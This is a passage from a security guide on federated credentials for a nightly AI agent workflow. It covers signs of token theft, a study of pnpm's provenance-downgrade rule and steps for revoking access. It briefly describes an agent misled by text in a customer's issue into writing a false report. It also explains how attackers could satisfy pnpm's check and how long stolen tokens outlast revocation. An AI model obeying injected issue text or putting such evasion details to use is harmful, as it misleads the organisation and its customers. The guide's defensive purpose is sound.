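A repeated token ID (`jti`) at an exchange is suspicious for a GitHub token. But Anthropic's Slack agents send the same identity token to a gateway with many requests, so Anthropic tells customers not to treat a repeated `jti` there as a replay.

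### Warning signs

Most warning signs appear only when somebody compares two of these records, and each can have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| A package or report appears during a run that failed | A later step failed after a legitimate upload |
| Somebody uses a credential after its job ended | A delayed log entry |
| An exchange has no matching run | An incomplete record |
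| A job makes more exchanges than its length explains | Retries after network errors |
| The history shows `jti_reused` | A retry that sent the old token again |
| A working job starts to fail on its subject | A renamed repository or a new environment |

According to SLSA, an alert for packages published from failed runs would have detected the TanStack release within minutes, whereas a check for the expected builder would have passed. The usual provenance tools don't check whether a run failed, so a project has to set up this alert itself.

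Use of a credential after its job has ended is harder to explain as legitimate. GitHub discards its hosted runner when the job finishes, so no legitimate process remains to use the credential. But Google Cloud warns that an attacker who has copied tokens can keep making requests with them after losing access to the machine.

An unusually high number of exchanges can reveal a thief who is still inside the job. Suppose the draft job runs for 30 minutes with 600-second access tokens and fetches a new identity token for each renewal. Anthropic's library renews 120 seconds before expiry, so it makes an exchange every 480 seconds, or four in 30 minutes. If the history shows nine, either the job had trouble renewing its tokens or some other code was also obtaining them.

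When an exchange fails with `jti_reused`, the administrator should find out who made the first, successful exchange. If the job's records show that it sent the same token twice, the job has a bug. If they show only one attempt, somebody else used the token first.

An agent misled by a customer's issue may show none of these signs. For example, it might write one false report at the usual hour during a successful run.

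### A package rule that looks for weaker evidence

A package manager can make one such comparison automatically before it installs anything. This matters for build-agent.yml because that workflow downloads packages for the agent's image. If a project normally publishes from a pipeline and a new version arrives without the usual evidence, somebody may have uploaded it with a stolen password or token. Since November 2025, pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, has had an optional setting that refuses any version whose evidence is weaker than the strongest evidence for an earlier version. It ranks publication through federation highest, then provenance, then no evidence.

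Santos-Grueiro measured how often this rule blocks ordinary installs and how many attacks it could catch. He tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and of 997 others chosen at random from recently updated packages. With pnpm 10.29.3, the rule blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%).

A single security fix caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. The maintainers of semver, a library that compares version numbers, fixed a flaw in version 7.5.2 in June 2023 and published it with provenance. A month later, a maintainer applied the same fix to the older 6.x series by hand and published it as 6.3.1, without provenance. pnpm refuses 6.3.1 as a "possible package takeover", so every package that needs it fails to install.

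pnpm could compare each version only with earlier ones in the same series, which would let semver 6.3.1 through. But it would also admit axios 0.30.4, a malicious version that an attacker published in an older series of that library in March 2026. To the rule, an honest fix made by hand and an attack with a stolen account look alike.

To estimate the benefit, Santos-Grueiro examined 1,654 packages that attackers had altered between April 2023 and September 2026. The rule needs an earlier version with evidence for comparison, and only 17.5% of the packages had one. That percentage is uncertain because two large campaigns account for about half of the packages, so he gives a range of 6.5% to 43.9%.

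Even where the rule has something to compare, an attacker who expects it can often get past it. In 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, pnpm's rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious versions. For 15 of those 17, the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence. For example, they could have produced provenance from their own repository, because pnpm checks that provenance exists but not which repository it names.

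A stricter check compares the full identity in the signing certificate, including the branch or tag. It raised at least one alert for 75.8% of the 165 npm and PyPI packages that had two or more suitably signed versions. Most of these alerts were harmless, because many projects sign each release from a new tag, which changes the identity. When Santos-Grueiro ignored the branch and tag, the share fell to 13.9%. He recommends requiring the same repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and still comparing branches for projects that maintain several series.

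The study assumes that the attacker has stolen a maintainer's token or account. Its threat model excludes an attacker who controls the project's own workflow, because that attacker's releases carry all the usual evidence. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through a project's own federation settings, and the rule flagged none of them. Attackers published the TanStack packages in this way.

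Waiting before installing a new version would have worked better against the reconstructed attacks. Half of the malicious versions were gone within about three hours, so a strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41, regardless of the evidence they carried. The rule flags the other five, so a team could reasonably use both. A delay should also help against a hijacked workflow if somebody discovers the attack in time, although the study didn't test that. However, a delay also holds back urgent security fixes for a day. Recent versions of pnpm wait one day by default, but they install a newer version anyway if no older one fits. A team has to set the delay explicitly to make it strict.

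When the rule blocks a legitimate fix, the team should exempt only that version of the package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories using the rule, 290 of which exempted whole packages. Exempting all of axios would have let in the attacker's version.

### Stopping the workflow and disabling the rule

If the evidence suggests that somebody has taken over the nightly agent, example-org should act in this order:

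1. Stop the workflow.
2. Disable the federation rules it uses.
3. Deal with the access tokens it has already received.
4. Replace any secret the run could read.
5. Review everything it published.

Stopping the workflow means cancelling the current run and disabling the workflow file, so that the schedule doesn't start it again the next night. This comes first because a running job can obtain tokens for every service that trusts it, and disabling one rule prevents this for only one service.

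The rules still need disabling, since another run might satisfy them. What happens to existing access tokens then depends on the provider.

| Credential issuer | Action | Effect on access tokens already issued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Archive the rule | They work until they expire |
| OpenAI, Codex beta | Disable the rule or provider | OpenAI revokes them |
| OpenAI API | Disable the mapping | Not specified, but they never outlive the identity token |
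| OpenRouter | Pause or delete the policy | They work for up to 15 minutes |
| Google Cloud | Disable the identity pool | Federated tokens stop working |

Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule* states that archiving stops new exchanges immediately but leaves issued tokens valid. Archiving also clears the rule's list of workspaces, so the administrator should first save a copy of the rule for the investigation. Anthropic refuses to archive an issuer or service account while an active rule refers to it, so the administrator has to archive the rule first. If the team suspects manage-access.yml, whose rule grants administrative access, a person has to archive that rule in the console, so the team should know in advance who can log in there at night.

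OpenAI recommends disabling a Codex rule in an emergency and archiving it only when the team no longer needs it. An OpenRouter administrator can cut off the remaining 15 minutes of access by disabling the API key behind the policy.

A Google Cloud identity pool is the group of outside identities that a project accepts. According to Google Cloud's *Manage workload identity pools and providers*, an administrator can delete a pool and restore it within 30 days. Disabling the pool is simpler, but re-enabling it makes any unexpired old tokens work again.

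### How long a stolen access token can last

In the worst case at Anthropic, a thief obtains a new access token just before the administrator archives the rule. That token lasts for the time the rule allows or twice the time the identity token had left, whichever is shorter.

| Lifetime in the rule | Lifetime of the identity token | Longest access after archiving |
|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 300 seconds (GitHub) | 600 seconds, or 10 minutes |
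| 86,400 seconds | 300 seconds (GitHub) | 600 seconds, or 10 minutes |
| 86,400 seconds | 3,600 seconds | 7,200 seconds, or 2 hours |
| 86,400 seconds | 86,400 seconds (Defakto's default) | 86,400 seconds, or 24 hours |

For the nightly agent on GitHub, the exposure lasts at most ten minutes under either setting. It can reach the full 24 hours only if the identity token has at least 12 hours left when it is exchanged, which requires raising Anthropic's one-hour limit on identity tokens, as Defakto's customers do. A 600-second rule limits the exposure to ten minutes with any issuer.

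Archiving the rule quickly matters most when identity tokens last a long time. Suppose a thief has a new, unused 24-hour identity token when example-org stops the agent, but nobody archives the 86,400-second rule. The thief can wait 12 hours and then exchange the token for 24 more hours of access, 36 hours in total. If the administrator archives the rule at once, the thief can have at most 24 hours. With GitHub's five-minute tokens, the thief gains nothing by waiting.

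In the nightly agent's case, the storage credential could last longer than the model credential, because Google Cloud's service-account tokens expire after an hour by default. Disabling the identity pool may not stop these tokens, since they belong to the service account, so the team should also remove the account's role on the bucket. The storage service checks that role on each request, so the token becomes useless there once the change takes effect, usually within minutes.

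### Replacing secrets and reviewing the output

The team next lists everything the run could read, whether or not the logs show that anyone took it. This list should be short for the nightly agent, because its tokens expire. An API key left in the runner's environment would need replacing, as would any password a customer had pasted into an issue. The team can't replace customers' other details, so it may have to tell those customers about the leak.

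To avoid an outage, Google Cloud generally advises giving every service that needs it a new credential before revoking the old one. That lets a thief keep using the old credential in the meantime. The nightly report can wait a day, so example-org should revoke first. It should then try the old credential to confirm that it fails, because Cline's attacker used a token that the team believed it had deleted.

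The output review should cover the whole period from the first suspicious run until the last access token expired, not just the time the jobs were running. Example-org has to check every report in the bucket from that period and find out whether anyone acted on a false one, for example by paying a refund. If a suspicious run could write to the build cache, the team should also clear the cache and rebuild any agent image made from it, even one with valid provenance.

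Before restarting the workflow, the team has to close the route the attacker used, whether that was a package, a cached file or the text of an issue. It should then create a new federation rule and repeat the refusal tests. It should re-enable the Google Cloud pool only after every old token has expired.
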